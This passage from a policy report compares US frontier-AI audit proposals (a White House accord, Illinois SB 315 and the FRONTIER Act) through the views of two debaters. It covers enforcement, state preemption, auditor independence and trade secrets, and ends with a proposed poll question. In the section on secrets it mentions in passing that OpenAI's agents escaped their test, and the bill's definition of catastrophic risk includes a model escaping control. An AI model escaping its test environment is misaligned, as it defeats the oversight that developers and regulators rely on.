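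| FRONTIER Act, large developers | A third party with no financial interest in the company | Whether the company follows its own safety plan | Yearly | Penalties of up to $1 million a day | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A verifier with a Commerce Department licence | Whether the plan and precautions are adequate | At least every six months | The company must respond, and the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | Bill |

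In each version the developer hires the auditor and would normally pay for the work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on his bill in November and a House vote in December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and audits before a model's release. Her framework is a set of principles, so a bill based on it would still have to spell out how the audits work. For Ruth and Carl, the most important detail would be whether a bad result stops the release, which would make the audit close to a licence rather than just a warning.

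### The two speeches rewritten

When Ruth and Carl have the texts in front of them, the moderator can ask them to turn each complaint into a claim that someone could check.

| What the speaker said | The claim about a text |
|---|---|
| Ruth: "nobody checks their work" | Under the accord, a company picks its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board |
| Ruth: "their promises mean nothing" | No official can fine a company for breaking the accord |
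| Ruth: "the government has to take control" | Congress should penalise a developer that refuses an audit or ignores its own safety plan |
| Carl: "Washington wants to run another industry" | The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department license verifiers and suspend a model in an emergency |
| Carl: "bury small companies in paperwork" | The audits would apply to companies that cannot afford them |
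| Carl: "leave their secrets for China to steal" | Auditors would see confidential material that a foreign government could steal from them |
| Carl: "tell the machines what to say" | An official who licenses verifiers could use that power to influence a model's political answers |

Trump and six large companies have already accepted outside checks on a company's safety work, so Carl does not have to defend the view that there should be none. Ruth does not have to defend a government takeover, because none of these texts would make the government an owner or put officials in charge of everyday decisions about a model. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing.

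The votes in Illinois also suggest agreement between the parties. SB 315 passed the state House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republican senators voted for it. These votes are a better test of party agreement than a unanimous vote on a vague resolution, because the law carries penalties. But it applies to only a handful of companies, most of them based in other states, so Illinois legislators risked offending few local employers.

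### After a bad audit

Suppose a developer promises in its published plan to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It then releases a model without the test, and an auditor finds out 30 days later.

Under the accord, the board committee should make sure that the company runs the test. Under the Illinois law, the state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow their own plans and would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so the company might owe up to $30 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $30 million in about 13 hours, so the publicity might worry it more than the fine.

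If the company runs the test it promised but the test is too easy, an auditor who only checks compliance would probably still pass the company. Akerman, a law firm, makes the same point about Illinois, where auditors decide whether developers are following their own protocols. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans, which should prevent the emptiest plans.

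For the largest companies, a verifier would also assess whether the precautions were adequate, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risks. If the verifier found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The developer could face penalties for not replying, or for misleading the Commerce Department in a required follow-up report. But the bill sets no specific penalty for leaving the weakness in place, although later regulations might. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only if the catastrophic risk was imminent.

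Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix problems earlier. By contrast, on the day of the accord the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had already described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements.

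The dispute divides Republicans from one another as well as from Democrats. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana. Obernolte is hardly a rebel, since Trump has endorsed him several times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The administration may also have left itself room to support legislation. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps", and a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

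Carl might accept a fine for breaking a published promise, because it resembles enforcing a contract, but still object to anyone with a government licence deciding whether the promise was good enough. This objection is much narrower than "hands off", and it would let him support half of the bill.

### Who may write the audit rules

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits. The ban applies to developers of every size, even though the federal audits cover only large ones. If Illinois wanted to audit a small company whose model was unusually good at designing toxins, the bill would prevent that without requiring a federal audit instead.

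Replacing the Illinois law would change less for the largest companies than claimed. The Illinois law and the July bill require similar yearly compliance audits, and both require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains the state law's deadlines. The main difference would come later, if Illinois wanted to make its rules stricter and Congress did not. State attorneys general would keep a role under the July bill, because they could choose to receive the audit reports and sue for the federal penalties.

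Democrats are divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Scott Peters of California, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan also praised a single national standard in July, but her November outline would let states go further than federal law. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft hours after its release (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Cantwell has opposed efforts to override state laws, and 26 attorneys general signed a bipartisan letter in September asking Congress to prohibit preemption (WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026)).

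Democrats, too, sometimes favour overriding a lower level of government. Illinois's law reserves the regulation of AI to the state and blocks local rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A Democrat in the state government can therefore favour uniform rules across Illinois while opposing them across the country. There may be good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a general objection to preemption would apply to both.

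### Auditors and the people they depend on

Ruth's best remaining objection is that a company chooses and pays its own auditors. The FRONTIER Act prohibits the most obvious conflicts of interest in compliance audits. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

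The bill is stricter with the verifiers of very large developers. These verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. In exchange, verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because injured people would have to prove wilful misconduct. A verifier would therefore depend on developers for its income and on an official for its licence, while the public would have little power to hold it liable.

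Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for its preemption clause and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel matters for auditor independence because if an auditor misses or ignores a problem, the company's employees may be the only people who know about it. The Illinois law has stronger provisions for internal reporting.

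California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. In its original form, SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state attorney general certify AI models. The incentive was a reward instead of a fine, since a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. In July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, California law still had no equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement.

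### Small companies and secrets

Carl's worry about small companies mostly disappears once he reads the thresholds. A start-up that earned $20 million and spent $30 million on AI over three years would not need an audit under either Illinois law or the federal bill. But a developer that spent $3 billion over three years and earned only $100 million in total would need an audit under the federal bill, though not under Illinois law.

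Carl could reply that governments tend to extend rules once they have them. The FRONTIER Act partly limits this risk, because the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to smaller companies. Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, supports the bill partly because it spares start-ups. A small developer that trained a model above the bill's computing threshold would still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but few companies that can afford that much computing are small in the ordinary sense.

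The worry about secrets is harder to dismiss. Auditors need to see test results, internal records and sometimes the systems themselves. In compliance audits, the bill would let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises. Companies could also remove trade secrets and security details from the reports they publish. But the Commerce Department would receive full copies of some documents and could ask for others, so Carl would have to trust the security of the government's computers as well as the auditor's.

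Ruth has the opposite complaint, that a company allowed to redact its security weaknesses might also redact embarrassing information. The bill requires the company to justify each redaction, and a state attorney general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction in a verifier's report. Houchin is closer to Ruth than to Carl here. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July, she said an incident like that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

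### What models may say

The audits in these texts cover catastrophic risks, not political opinions. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons, crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot's views on immigration fall outside that definition, so a verifier could not use it to mark a company down for them.

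The accord is less precise. Companies promise to monitor their models' "alignment", which usually means how well a model's behaviour matches its makers' intentions, and could cover political answers. But each company decides what it intends and which auditor to hire. The federal government has a clearer influence on political content through what it buys, so someone who fears that officials will shape what models say should probably look at Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" in federal purchases before the audit bills.

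The administration could still apply pressure indirectly. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses verifiers, and a company that had annoyed the administration might worry about an unfavourable assessment. On the right, David Sacks and Adam Thierer have warned about this kind of leverage, and Democrats who remember the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic have reason to share their concern.

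The FRONTIER Act would, however, limit the president in one respect. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons and notify Congress, and the first order would lapse after 45 days at most. Officials could still use another law if they gave another reason, so the clause might not have prevented the June export order. Even so, an opponent of government control who wants to restrain this president could prefer the bill to no law.

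### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Each remaining disagreement has a part that evidence could settle and a part that it could not.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Evidence that would help | Question of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Do companies fix what auditors find if nobody can fine them? | How quickly companies correct problems under the accord in 2027 and under Illinois law from 2028 | Should the state punish a company before anyone is hurt? |
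| State law | How much do different audit rules add to a developer's costs? | Audit bills for companies that face one set of rules and companies that face several | Who should decide when a state wants more protection than Congress does? |
| Independence | Do auditors chosen by the company find fewer problems? | A second audit of the same companies by auditors chosen at random | Is it worse to depend on a company or on an official? |
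| Small companies | Do firms below the thresholds end up paying for audits anyway? | Whether investors and customers start to demand them | How much should a small firm spend on preventing an unlikely disaster? |
| Secrets | Do auditors leak? | Breaches traced to auditors or to government copies of their reports | How much is the public entitled to know? |
| What models say | Do audits influence political answers? | Published reports, licensing decisions, and models' answers before and after an audit | Is a useful power worth having if a later official might abuse it? |

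The bill already provides for some of this evidence. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are. The comparison between the accord and the Illinois law will be harder to interpret because the largest developers will probably be subject to both, so nobody will know whether a company acted because of its promise or the law.

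Ruth and Carl may still disagree after seeing all of it. If company-chosen auditors missed a third of serious problems, Ruth would want officials to choose the auditors, while Carl might accept that failure rate to keep officials out.

### Asking voters about audits

In two of the polls described earlier, clear majorities of both parties favoured government checks, with the Maryland survey covering audits of decision-making programs and the AI Policy Institute's poll covering a review of the most advanced models. Neither result shows what voters think of the accord, the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act, because private auditors do the checking in all three.

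A pollster could put the Illinois version to voters like this:

> Some people want a law that would make the companies building the most powerful AI models hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether each company follows its own published safety plan. The government could fine a company that refused. Supporters say companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. Opponents say audits could expose company secrets without making AI safer. Do you favor or oppose this law, or are you unsure?

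The question describes the auditor as "outside" because "independent" sounds like praise, and the auditor's independence is part of the dispute. "Hire" makes clear who pays, and "its own published safety plan" makes clear that the auditor doesn't certify a model as safe. The question mentions the fine because respondents might otherwise assume a much harsher penalty, or none. It mentions no politician or party, and the two arguments are about the same length. Half of the respondents should hear the opponents' argument first.

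The pollster could then change one detail at a time for randomly chosen groups. One group might hear that the government licenses the auditor, and another that Congress would stop states from adding stricter audits. With about 1,000 people from each party and a design effect of 1.4, the margin of error on the partisan gap would be about 5 points. For a comparison between two halves of one party's sample, it would be about 7 points, small enough to detect an 11-point drop like the one in the Verasight experiment. A smaller effect could easily be missed, so a pollster with a limited budget should test one change with large groups rather than divide the sample among four.
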